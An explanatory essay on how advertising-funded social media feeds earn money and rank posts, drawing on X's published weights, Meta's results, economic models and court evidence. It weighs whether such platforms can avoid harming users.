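# Can engagement-optimised, advertising-funded social media be made free of harmful effects?

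## How an advertising-funded feed earns money and chooses what to show

Social media platforms are services where people publish posts and view and respond to those of others. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) are among the largest. They are free to join, and the companies that run them earn most of their money from advertising. Most users who open one of these services see a feed, a stream of posts that software puts together for each of them. Critics blame the feed, and companies' efforts to hold people's attention with it, for compulsive use, lost sleep, poor mental health among teenagers, the spread of false news and a more hostile politics. Others think the evidence for these harms is weak, or that a company could fix its product without giving up advertising. Much of the disagreement is about how closely a company's revenue depends on what its feed shows.

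Advertising became the usual way to fund social media early on. Ethan Zuckerman was one of the first employees of Tripod, a web-hosting company that resembled a social network. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman recount that Tripod tried dozens of revenue models in five years, including subscriptions, a cut of mutual-fund sales and branded T-shirts, and that advertising was the one investors would fund. They give two reasons why advertising suits social networks. First, a social network becomes more useful to each user as more people join, which is called a network effect, and charging for access would keep people out. Second, users reveal a lot about themselves through what they post and read, and advertisers want that information.

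### Selling impressions by auction

The platform sells impressions, each of which is one showing of one advertisement to one user. When somebody opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, runs an instant auction among advertisers for the space in that person's feed. Meta says it does this billions of times a day. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists the inputs: the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that this user will respond to the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance. Meta combines them into a total value, which determines the ad that appears.

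Advertisers rarely set a bid for each impression. Meta's software bids on their behalf, as the marketing educator Jon Loomer (2025) explains, and a lower bid can beat the highest one if its ad is better. Advertisers can also choose what they pay for, and Meta's developer documentation lists impressions, clicks and other actions as options. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar arrangement, in which an advertiser who chooses to pay for conversions (such as purchases or sign-ups) pays only for those the ads deliver. Under any of these arrangements, the platform earns more from an impression that is more likely to lead to something an advertiser wants.

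This is why targeting, the choice of ads to suit the individual user, raises prices. In an invented example, a running-shoe shop will pay $20 for a sale and a bank will pay $100 for a new account. If the platform knows nothing about its users, it might estimate the chance of a shoe sale at 1 in 10,000 per impression and the chance of a new account at 1 in 20,000. The impression is then worth 0.2 cents to the shop and 0.5 cents to the bank, so the bank wins the auction. If the platform learns that a certain user runs every morning, its estimate of the chance of a shoe sale might rise to 1 in 1,000. An impression for this user is then worth 2 cents to the shop, four times what it is worth to the bank. The shop may not have to pay the full 2 cents if no other bidder comes close, so precise targeting does not raise every price. But if several shoe shops are bidding, competition pushes the price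 towards 2 cents.

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, a study of Facebook users in the United States, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) found that people clicked on markedly fewer ads when a browser extension showed them ads chosen for somebody else. They also stress that targeting lets a platform charge advertisers different rates for different groups of users.

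Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman distinguish two kinds of ad targeting by the data they use. The main form, which they call surveillant advertising, tracks what people do and uses it to predict what they might buy. The alternative uses openly available information, such as the topic of a page or the interests people list in their profiles. It usually earns less, although a platform with a devoted professional community can do well from it. Under the surveillant model, each minute of use adds to revenue in two ways, because it makes room for more impressions and yields information that helps to price later ones.

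### From minutes to revenue

The advertising income of a feed is the product of five quantities:

revenue = users × minutes per user × items per minute × ad load × price per impression

Ad load is advertising's share of what a user sees in the feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues calculate advertising revenue from price, ad load, time spent and number of users, then add it up across different types of user. They measured an average ad load of about 13% on Facebook, 11% on X and 9% on Reddit.

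Suppose a person spends 30 minutes a day in a feed and scrolls past 4 items a minute, or 120 items a day. At an ad load of 13%, about 16 of those items are ads. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand impressions, a plausible round figure, the platform earns about 16 cents a day from this person and would earn roughly $16 million a day from a hundred million such people.

Because the quantities multiply, a 10% rise in any one of them adds 10% to revenue if the others stay the same. But more ads make a feed less pleasant, so users might spend less time on it. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, here the percentage change in time spent when ad load changes by 1%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat advertising as an attention price, which users put up with instead of paying money. Their experiment found an elasticity below 0.1, meaning that users hardly change their time on the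 feed in response to ad load. Ad load also differs between users, and lasting differences between them accounted for about two-thirds of its daily variation on Facebook. In the researchers' model, a platform that maximises profit shows more ads to people who tolerate them and fewer to people whose presence keeps others on the service.

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.60 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of it, close to 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The number of ad impressions grew by 10% and the average price per ad by 14%. Together, these increases give growth of about 25%, nearly all of the 26% rise in advertising revenue.

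New users explain little of this growth. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reported for the Chinese outlet DoNews that 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps in the same quarter, only 3% more than a year before. So the average user saw about 7% more ads, and each ad cost more. The totals don't show whether people spent longer on the apps, moved through them faster or met a higher ad load. The pattern was much the same in the previous quarter, when impressions grew 14%, price 12% and daily users 3% (Meta, 2026). Spread over 92 days and 3.64 billion people, the third quarter's advertising revenue comes to about 19 cents per person per day. That is close to the illustration's 16 cents partly by luck, because the real average covers rich and poor countries, and apps with many ads and with few.

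Meta's operating income fell by 37% to $13 billion in the third quarter because the company booked a charge of almost $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the mental health of teenagers. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that operating income would have been $22.9 billion without the charge, up from $20.5 billion a year earlier. At the quarter's pace, advertisers pay Meta the amount of the charge in about two weeks.

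### How the feed chooses posts

A platform can influence how long people stay mainly by choosing which posts to show and in what order. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which puts first the posts that a model predicts will get the most engagement from each user. Engagement means measured activity, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook selects and orders posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The system first gathers all the posts it could show, leaving out those that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A small, fast model then cuts them to about 500. Larger models predict how the user will respond to each remaining post, and the system turns these predictions into a score. The posts appear in order of score, with some adjustments,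 for instance to avoid showing several videos in a row. Separate systems supply the ads and suggested posts from strangers.

Meta says it aims to show people what they will find most valuable and relevant. The predictions it lists are mostly about behaviour, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the other site. The inputs include how many seconds a person has spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how many times they have scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week. The system therefore infers value largely from engagement. This inference is often reasonable, but it is wrong when people linger over things they would rather not have seen. How often that happens is one of the main points in dispute.

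Meta's description leaves out how much each prediction counts. The best public source for these weights is X, which released part of its ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from the Center for Social Media and Politics at New York University, found a formula much like Facebook's, in which a like counted half as much as a retweet. X published new code in January 2026 without the weights, and researchers dismissed it as "redacted", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added its working weights on 13 August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian site SecurityLab.

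*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, traces a single request. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and for these a model searches for posts that suit what it has learned about the user. For every candidate, the ranking model then makes about sixty predictions. It estimates the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, and also the probability that the user will mute, block or report. A few predictions are amounts, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking. X's own summary of the code calls the final score a weighted combination of these predictions:

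score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … 

The August weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for a report. The table applies these five weights to two posts, using invented predictions. The real sum has many more terms.

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo: prediction | Adds to score | Angry political claim: prediction | Adds to score |
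|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 10 s | 0.040 | 25 s | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.158 | | 0.403 |

The political claim scores much higher than the photo, although the user is less likely to like it and fifty times as likely to report it. Replies account for most of the difference. But if the predicted chance of a report were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, the claim's score would drop to 0.052 and the photo would rank higher. The formula has no term for anger or falsehood, so whether it favours angry or false posts depends on how people react to them and how the company weights those reactions.

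These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, and the formula does not count the likes or reports that a post has already received. Many people misread the weights after the August release, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large for them to affect the score.

After adding up each post's score, X makes several adjustments. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%, so that one account cannot fill the feed. The system may also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around sixteenth place, to test it with users. Fifty posts remain after scoring, and 35 reach the user. X adds the ads last. The software separates brand-safe posts from the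 rest and can reorder the feed so that ads appear only beside suitable posts. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman argue that advertising makes a platform answerable first to advertisers, and this step is a small example.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023 that platforms often change these weights. X has continued to do so, if Mick, a user who follows each release, has read the code correctly in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick reported that in December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, down from −43.2 in August.

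Companies mostly use A/B tests to decide whether to make such changes. Engineers divide users at random into two groups, give one the new version of the feed and leave the other with the old, and compare the groups after some days or weeks. Suppose a team wants to know whether replies deserve a weight of 6 instead of 5. It gives the new weight to 1% of users and measures time spent, posts written, ads seen and retention (the share of users still active after a given time). If the measures the company cares about improve, everyone gets the new weight. X's published code also contains a tool for a related kind of experiment. The tool sorts each pair of post and viewer into one of a hundred stable groups so that engineers can withhold a chosen percentage of posts, which is zero by default.

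Large companies run tests like this constantly, and even very small effects are valuable. One per cent more time on Meta's apps, at an unchanged ad load and price, would be worth about $630 million a quarter. The choice of measures therefore matters at least as much as the choice of weights. A test that records time spent and retention will detect a change that keeps people in the app for an extra minute, but it won't detect that they slept worse unless the company also asks them about their sleep.

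Other features work with ranking to raise the same quantities in the revenue formula. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts as the user scrolls, so the feed has no last page at which to stop. Autoplay starts a video, or the next one, without a tap, so users keep watching unless they decide to stop. Visible like counts guide readers to popular posts and give the people who post a public score to come back and check. Push notifications, which appear on a phone's screen when the app is not open, bring users back to the app.

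### What "free of harmful effects" could mean

People who ask whether such a platform can be made harmless do not all have the same standard in mind.

Taken literally, "free of harmful effects" means that nobody is harmed. No communication service of this size could meet that standard. If Meta's apps seriously harmed only one in 10,000 of their daily users, they would harm 364,000 people. Bullying and fraud also happen by telephone, by email and in group chats that carry no ads, so we learn little about advertising when a service fails this standard.

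A narrower standard is that the business model should cause no harm. Testing this means comparing the service with a version that is funded differently or ranks posts for a different goal. The standard counts sleep that a teenager loses because a company tuned the feed to maximise time spent, but not abuse that would occur anyway. Nobody can observe a second Instagram that differs only in how it earns money, so researchers have to estimate the difference from experiments that change one part at a time, such as the ranking, the ads or the notifications.

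The most permissive standard is that a platform does more good than harm. A platform could meet it while badly harming some people, as long as others benefit enough, so someone has to decide how many small conveniences outweigh one case of depression. Heavy use doesn't prove that a platform meets this standard, since people may stay mainly because their friends are there.

The answer may depend on the standard used. A platform could do more good than harm overall, yet earn its money in a way that causes damage it might have avoided. It could also remove every harm that comes from advertising and still be bad for some users.

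## The case that advertising funding makes harm unavoidable

Some critics think that a company that sells attention will end up harming people whatever its managers intend. Their argument starts from the fact that people have limited attention, with or without advertising. In 1971 Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist writing about how organisations should cope with growing amounts of information, pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that people need to allocate their attention efficiently among too many sources. Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon* (2015) reproduces the passage.

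Businesses had long profited from the same scarcity. In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the legal scholar Tim Wu follows them from the cheap newspapers of the 1830s to social media. They drew audiences with free or inexpensive material and resold the attention to advertisers. Evans estimates in *The Economics of Attention Markets* that American adults spent 437 billion hours on ad-supported media in 2016, or nearly five hours a day each. Wu has also proposed that competition authorities use "attention costs" in place of prices when they examine free services, as Aridor notes in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (2022). These costs include a worse product as well as more advertising, so they are broader than the attention price, which covers only the advertising.

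Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, added competition to this picture. Harris argues that because attention is finite, companies must keep finding stronger ways to hold it, and that a company which holds back gives up its users' time to one which doesn't. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. People have a limited amount of attention to give.
2. A platform that lives on advertising earns more when people give it more of their attention.
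3. Some posts and features that harm people also hold their attention for longer than harmless ones would.
4. A platform that gives up these posts and features loses its users' time to platforms that keep them.
5. No company can go on losing time, and the revenue that comes with it, to its rivals.

If all five premises are true, every advertising-funded platform that survives will harm some of its users to hold their attention. Nobody disputes that attention is limited, and the revenue formula supports the link between attention and income. Critics and defenders disagree mainly about how often holding users' attention harms them, and about what happens to a company that gives up some attention to avoid that harm.

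### Why harmful posts can pay

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows how content that makes users worse off can keep them on a platform for longer, even if they make no mistakes. In the model, people decide whether to use a platform and for how long, and the platform decides what share of the feed is harmful. Harmful posts lower the benefit a user gets from the platform as a whole, but they can raise the benefit of staying for one more minute. For example, someone who comes across strangers insulting their football club might wish they had never seen the thread, yet want to read to the end and reply.

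Economists call two things complementary when having more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If harmful posts are complementary to time on the platform, adding them has two opposite effects on total time:

change in total time = (remaining users × extra minutes each) − (users who leave × minutes each used to spend)

An advertising-funded platform profits from harmful posts when they increase the total time users spend on it, as long as advertisers don't cut what they pay by too much. A subscription platform earns nothing from the extra time. The most it can charge is what the service is worth to the user, and harmful posts reduce that amount.

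In an invented example, a user spends 50 minutes a day on a feed without harmful posts, and the feed is worth $6 a month to them. Adding harmful posts raises their time to 60 minutes a day but lowers the feed's value to them to $4 a month. Advertising brings in 0.52 cents a minute, as in the earlier revenue example.

| | Without harmful posts | With harmful posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | +20% |
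| Advertising revenue per month | $7.80 | $9.36 | +20% |
| Highest possible subscription fee per month | $6 | $4 | −33% |

The advertising-funded company gains $1.56 a month from the harmful posts and the user loses $2. Both would be better off if the user paid the company $1.80 a month to leave the posts out, but a service that charges nothing has no way to make that bargain. But the company's gain disappears if more than one user in six leaves because of the posts, or if advertisers cut their price per impression by more than a sixth.

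In the model, harm can be profitable, but whether this holds in practice depends on how people react to real posts. There is some evidence that it does. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced both the time users spent on social media and advertising impressions.

The advantage of subscriptions also depends on the assumption that users don't care how active other people are. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski drop this assumption and find that a subscription platform may show harmful posts too. Suppose the harmful posts in the example make everybody more active, and this extra activity makes the feed worth $2.50 more to each user. The company could then charge up to $6.50, which is more than it could charge for the harmless feed. They add that this outcome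 is more likely when the platform has many users and few of them would leave over a higher fee. Since network effects are strong in social media, the case for subscriptions is weaker than the basic model suggests.

The appendix also covers moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules. In the model, an advertising-funded platform can profit from both putting harmful posts in the feed and removing some of them. Users may like to see a platform punish rule-breakers, and some will stay because of it. Critics of the argument might say that companies' heavy spending on moderation would make little sense if harmful posts were good for business, but this result means that a large moderation budget is weak evidence that a company has stopped profiting from harm.

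This kind of harm can arise even when the posts themselves are harmless. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a model by Holden and fellow researchers in which people post and take part to keep up with their peers. Visible counts of likes and followers strengthen this pressure. The pressure makes the network grow, which can benefit the platform even though users are worse off. Instagram tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021, with the stated aim of making the app less of a competition, but then made the change optional.

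### When people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes how a feed can harm people even when the company wants only to make them happy. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, assuming the guest wants more, but the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. The host's assumption would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

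In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if a post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay, looking ahead and comparing the feed with other uses of the time. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered self is still interested.
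- v is the average value of a post to the considered self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time it takes to view a post.

Kleinberg and colleagues derive the average length of a visit, and the average benefit to the considered self:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants. The second covers the overrun, when the impulsive self keeps scrolling and the user gives up W for each post and gets nothing in return. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self stays away from the platform.

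The table uses invented values (q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1), under which the considered self wants ten posts on average.

| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that treated longer visits as a sign of happier users would keep moving down this table. Its figures would improve at every step until the user suddenly quit, and visits would be longest when the user got nothing out of them. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

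Longer visits can also be a sign that users are benefiting. If no post appeals to the impulsive self but the considered self stays interested for longer, with q at about 0.933, the visit again lasts 15 posts and the net benefit is 7.5. Visit length alone cannot distinguish this feed from the one that leaves users with no net benefit. Posts may also become both more valuable and more compulsive, in which case time and benefit rise together at first but later diverge.

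This model supports the claim that maximising engagement can harm people, but it suggests that advertising is less to blame, because a subscription service that judged its feed by viewing time would make the same mistake. Advertising matters more once the company understands its users. If surveys showed that users got nothing from the compulsive 15-post visit, a company that charges a fee would have good reason to return to the 10-post version, because people pay for what benefits them. A company that sells impressions would earn 50% more from the longer visit, so it would be tempted to leave the feed alone, even though users who get nothing from a service are close to leaving it.

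In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied how habit and poor self-control affect social media use. They paid some participants to cut their use for three weeks and observed how far the habit weakened. They also looked for people who planned to use an app less and then failed to. According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, they found that habit and poor self-control together account for about a third of social media use. People may well endorse the other two-thirds on reflection.

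The gap also affects estimates of what platforms are worth to people. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, studied how people responded to being paid to use Facebook less and to having ads removed. They worked on behalf of Meta in an antitrust case and presented some of this research there. They estimate that Facebook gives the average user a benefit of $3.37 a day, after subtracting 68 cents for the nuisance of the ads. If this is right, advertising is a cheap way to pay for a valuable service. But the calculation assumes that people spend time on Facebook only when it is worth it to them, so it counts even the minutes they later regret as a benefit.

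### Does one platform's gain come from another?

Harris's argument assumes that companies are tempted to do harm and that rivals will take users' time from any company that resists. The purest form of the second assumption is that attention is zero-sum, so every minute one platform gains comes from another.

Imagine two platforms, A and B, with the same users, who spend 100 minutes a day on the two together. Each platform can choose whether to show harmful posts. If only one does, it takes 10 of those minutes from the other.

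| | B leaves harmful posts out | B shows harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves harmful posts out | A 50 minutes, B 50 minutes | A 40 minutes, B 60 minutes |
| A shows harmful posts | A 60 minutes, B 40 minutes | A 50 minutes, B 50 minutes |

A gets 10 more minutes by showing the posts whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both show them and end up with the same 50 minutes they would have had if neither did, while their users have a worse feed. If the posts also cost the companies money, such as moderators' wages, both would earn more if they could agree to stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

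Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, blame weak competition instead. In their view, people stay on the dominant platforms because everybody else is there, so the companies can neglect what users want and concentrate on what advertisers will pay for. Existing rivals, they add, also depend on advertising and have the same incentives. TikTok's arrival set off a wave of new feed designs, but they say these were mostly better ways to predict engagement. Wu's position is closer to theirs than to Harris's, since Goodman and colleagues count Wu among those who see social media as a set of separate, highly concentrated markets.

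Much of the evidence on competition came out in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, had accused Meta of preserving a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook and Instagram compete only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, because people use these four to keep up with friends. Meta replied that it also competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. In November 2025 the judge agreed with Meta and found that it had no monopoly. The ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes several occasions when people lost access to an app:

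- India banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. An expert for Meta compared this with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier usage had matched India's. There, time on Facebook had not changed and time on Instagram had risen by only about 25%.
- TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025. Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure, and Facebook 10% or 12% more.
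- Meta's own apps went down for several hours in October 2021. TikTok gained the most time from this, followed by YouTube.

The short outages probably exaggerate the effect, because people already holding their phones will open another app. The Indian ban is more informative, since it lasted and affected everyone's friends at once.

Meta's response to TikTok fits the two-platform game quite well, because competition pushed Meta to copy a more absorbing design. Meta built Reels, a feed of short videos much like TikTok's, and spent about $4 billion on it in 2024. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of Meta's apps, so the company gave up advertising revenue in the short term to keep its users' time. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

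The court had to decide whether TikTok and YouTube compete with Meta strongly enough to rule out a monopoly. Such competition is a much weaker condition than zero-sum attention, which requires that nearly all the time users stop spending on one platform go to another.

The experiment by Goodman and colleagues comes closer to testing the stronger claim. This is the payment experiment that the judge called the best single piece of evidence in the case, so the study and the ruling are not independent evidence. In June 2023 the researchers offered randomly chosen American adults $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Software on the participants' Android phones recorded how they spent their time on the phone. About 3,500 people took part in the Facebook experiment and 2,768 in the Instagram one. Over the last three weeks of the four-week experiment, the payments reduced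 Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35.

| Where the time went | Time cut from Facebook | Time cut from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The other of these two apps | 5% | 13% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| All other phone apps, such as games and browsers | 42% | 26% |
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |

Only 19% of the time cut from Facebook, and about 45% of the time cut from Instagram, went to the other large social apps. Part of that stayed within Meta, because people moved between Facebook and Instagram. Some of the browser time may have gone to social media websites, which would make these shares somewhat too low. The "off the phone" category overstates time away from screens, since it includes televisions and laptops as well as sleep, work and conversation. The Instagram figure for time off the phone is also imprecise, with a margin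 of error that runs from about zero to nearly 60%.

The same experiment could support Meta in court because the judge also looked at which apps gained more than their usual share of people's time. When people cut their Instagram use, only about a tenth of the freed time went to TikTok, but that was 2.7 times the share expected from their earlier habits. This makes TikTok a close substitute for Instagram.

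Independent evidence supports this. Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, used parental-control software to block Instagram or YouTube on people's phones and found that they spent a substantial part of the freed time away from screens. According to the working paper, Aridor followed 374 people in 2021, mostly from university research pools, and blocked one of the two apps for a week or two for about two-thirds of them.

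The people who lost access to Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps, but this was only about 4 minutes a day. Their total time on social apps, including Instagram, fell by nearly 19 minutes a day, which suggests that roughly a fifth of their Instagram time moved to other social apps. The people who lost access to YouTube spent 15.1% more time on social apps and no more on other entertainment apps. Their total phone use fell by 51 minutes a day, and few of them made up for it on a computer.

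Both experiments may understate how much time platforms take from each other in the long run, because they changed the behaviour of a few people while their friends stayed where they were. Aridor expects more switching after a longer shutdown, when whole groups of friends could move together, and India's experience fits this. Some older evidence also supports the idea that online time is a fixed pool. *The Empirical Economics of Online Attention* (Boik, Greenstein and Prince, 2016) concluded that better websites change which sites American households visit but leave their general pattern of attention the same.

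The evidence as a whole doesn't support the strict claim that attention is zero-sum. Large social apps compete hard with one another, but when people in the two experiments cut back on them, they spent most of the freed time outside these apps.

### If the time comes from sleep and offline life

Researchers know less about what people give up when they use social media more. Teenagers' sleep is the most common worry. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) reports on a study of phone records from 657 American adolescents, who used their phones for an average of 50 minutes between 10 pm and 6 am on school nights. Social media made up more than 65% of that time. Platforms are getting attention at hours when many teenagers ought to be asleep, but we can't tell from these figures how many of them would have been asleep without a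 phone.

Two other studies found no such loss. Rohlke (2025) found that Australian children aged 10 to 13 watched less television and video after they got their first mobile phone, with no sign that they slept or exercised less. *When "Time Online" Tells Us Little* (2026), a preprint on 85 adolescents, reports that the time they spent on social media did not affect how disrupted their sleep was. Neither study settles the matter, because the first is about phones in general and the second is small. The extra time spent on social media may come as much from television as from sleep.

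The outcome of the two-platform game depends on where the extra minutes come from. Suppose again that harmful posts win a platform 10 extra minutes, but that only part of this time comes from the other platform. The table shows the outcome for four shares. The middle two are the shares of time that moved from Instagram and Facebook to other large social apps in the experiment by Goodman and colleagues. Using them assumes that platforms gain time from the same places they lose it to.

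| Share of the extra time that comes from the other platform | Only A shows harmful posts | Both show them | Minutes each would lose if both stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A 60, B 40 | 50 each | 0 |
| 45% | A 60, B 45.5 | 55.5 each | 5.5 |
| 19% | A 60, B 48.1 | 58.1 each | 8.1 |
| 0% | A 60, B 50 | 60 each | 10 |

In every row, A gains 10 minutes by showing the harmful posts, whatever B does. The temptation to show them comes from selling attention and would exist without competition. Competition determines how badly a company does if it holds back alone. When all the extra time comes from rivals, a company that leaves the posts out falls to 40 minutes and might not survive. When none of it comes from rivals, the company keeps its 50 minutes and only misses a chance to grow. At the shares from the experiment, it would lose between 2 and 5 minutes to a rival that showed the posts, which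 would hurt but probably wouldn't ruin it. On the evidence so far, "unavoidable" is therefore too strong a word for the effect of competition on a company that holds back.

The cost of a ban that applied to both platforms would also depend on where the extra time comes from. If the platforms only take it from each other, a ban would cost them nothing, and they ought to welcome it. If most of it comes from sleep, television and the rest of life, a ban would shrink the whole industry's revenue, and the companies would have a reason to fight it together.

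Users also have more at stake in that case. If a teenager loses ten minutes of sleep to a platform, that does harm even if they watch only cookery videos, and the company could remove every harmful post from its feed without restoring the lost sleep. If the teenager would otherwise have spent those ten minutes on another platform, they sleep just as long, so any harm depends on the posts.

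## The case that an advertising-funded platform can reform itself

Reformers accept that harmful posts can keep people on a platform for longer, but they think pursuing that extra time is a commercial mistake. They argue that a company's profit depends on people using the service for years, and that people who keep regretting their time on it will eventually leave. Bill Ready, the chief executive of Pinterest, compares the usual feed to a road where drivers slow down to look at a crash. Software that learns only from what people look at will show them more crashes, although most would say afterwards that they never want to see another. "There's a good business in positivity," Ready told Marioni (2025), in *The decision that tanked Pinterest’s stock*.

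Some arithmetic shows how patient the company has to be. In the earlier example, harmful posts raised advertising revenue from $7.80 to $9.36 per user per month. Suppose now that 2% of users leave each month without these posts and 3% leave with them. Over the whole time that a new user stays, the company can expect to earn:

expected revenue per user = revenue per month / share of users who leave each month

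| Expected revenue per new user | Without harmful posts | With harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $84 | $96 |
| First five years | $274 | $262 |
| As long as the user stays | $390 | $312 |

The harmful feed is ahead for almost four years, so a manager who has to show results this year would choose it. The long-run loss also depends on the invented rates of leaving. Harmful posts raise monthly revenue by 20% here, so they lose money in the end only if they raise the monthly rate of leaving by more than a fifth, from 2% to above 2.4%. The threshold is somewhat higher for a company that would rather have a dollar now than in ten years. On the other hand, each departure makes the service less useful to the friends who remain, which the formula leaves out.

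Reformers can also point to advertisers, who don't want their products to appear next to ugly posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) lists satisfying advertisers among the reasons platforms care about the quality of posts. This pressure works faster than the pressure to retain users, because an advertiser can lower its bids the same day. But it addresses only some of the harm. X's software can keep ads away from unsuitable posts while leaving those posts in the feed, and an advertiser has little reason to object to a teenager watching cookery videos at one in the morning.

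### What people who build feeds agreed on

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a one-day workshop on 20 draft propositions about non-engagement signals, which are evidence of a post's value other than engagement, such as a survey answer or a quality rating. The 18 participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. Two of the authors work at Pinterest and two at LinkedIn. Some of the support for the propositions is public, much of it in leaked Facebook documents. The rest comes from participants' accounts of their own companies' unpublished experiments, which readers can't check.

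The participants did not want to abandon engagement-based ranking. They agreed that it increases both time spent and retention compared with showing posts in chronological order. They also agreed that engagement that shows effort and intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, is a better sign that someone will keep using the service than a quick like.

Their main point in the reformers' favour was that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention further. Many participants had found that low-quality posts tend to get more engagement, especially when they deal with politics or health or when people share them widely. Posts that appeal to a varied audience tend to be better than posts that appeal to one political camp. A platform that ranks for quality therefore gives up some engagement at first, and two experiments suggest that it can get this back:

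- Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts than other people. After two years they were less active than other people.
- YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

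An ordinary launch test, which lasts one or two weeks, would probably have favoured the trashier feed in both cases. Some companies also withhold a set of changes from a group of users, called a holdout group, for six to twelve months. Even that might have been too short at Facebook, where the effect reversed at some point between one month and two years. Facebook's test of sending fewer notifications also took a long time to show a benefit.

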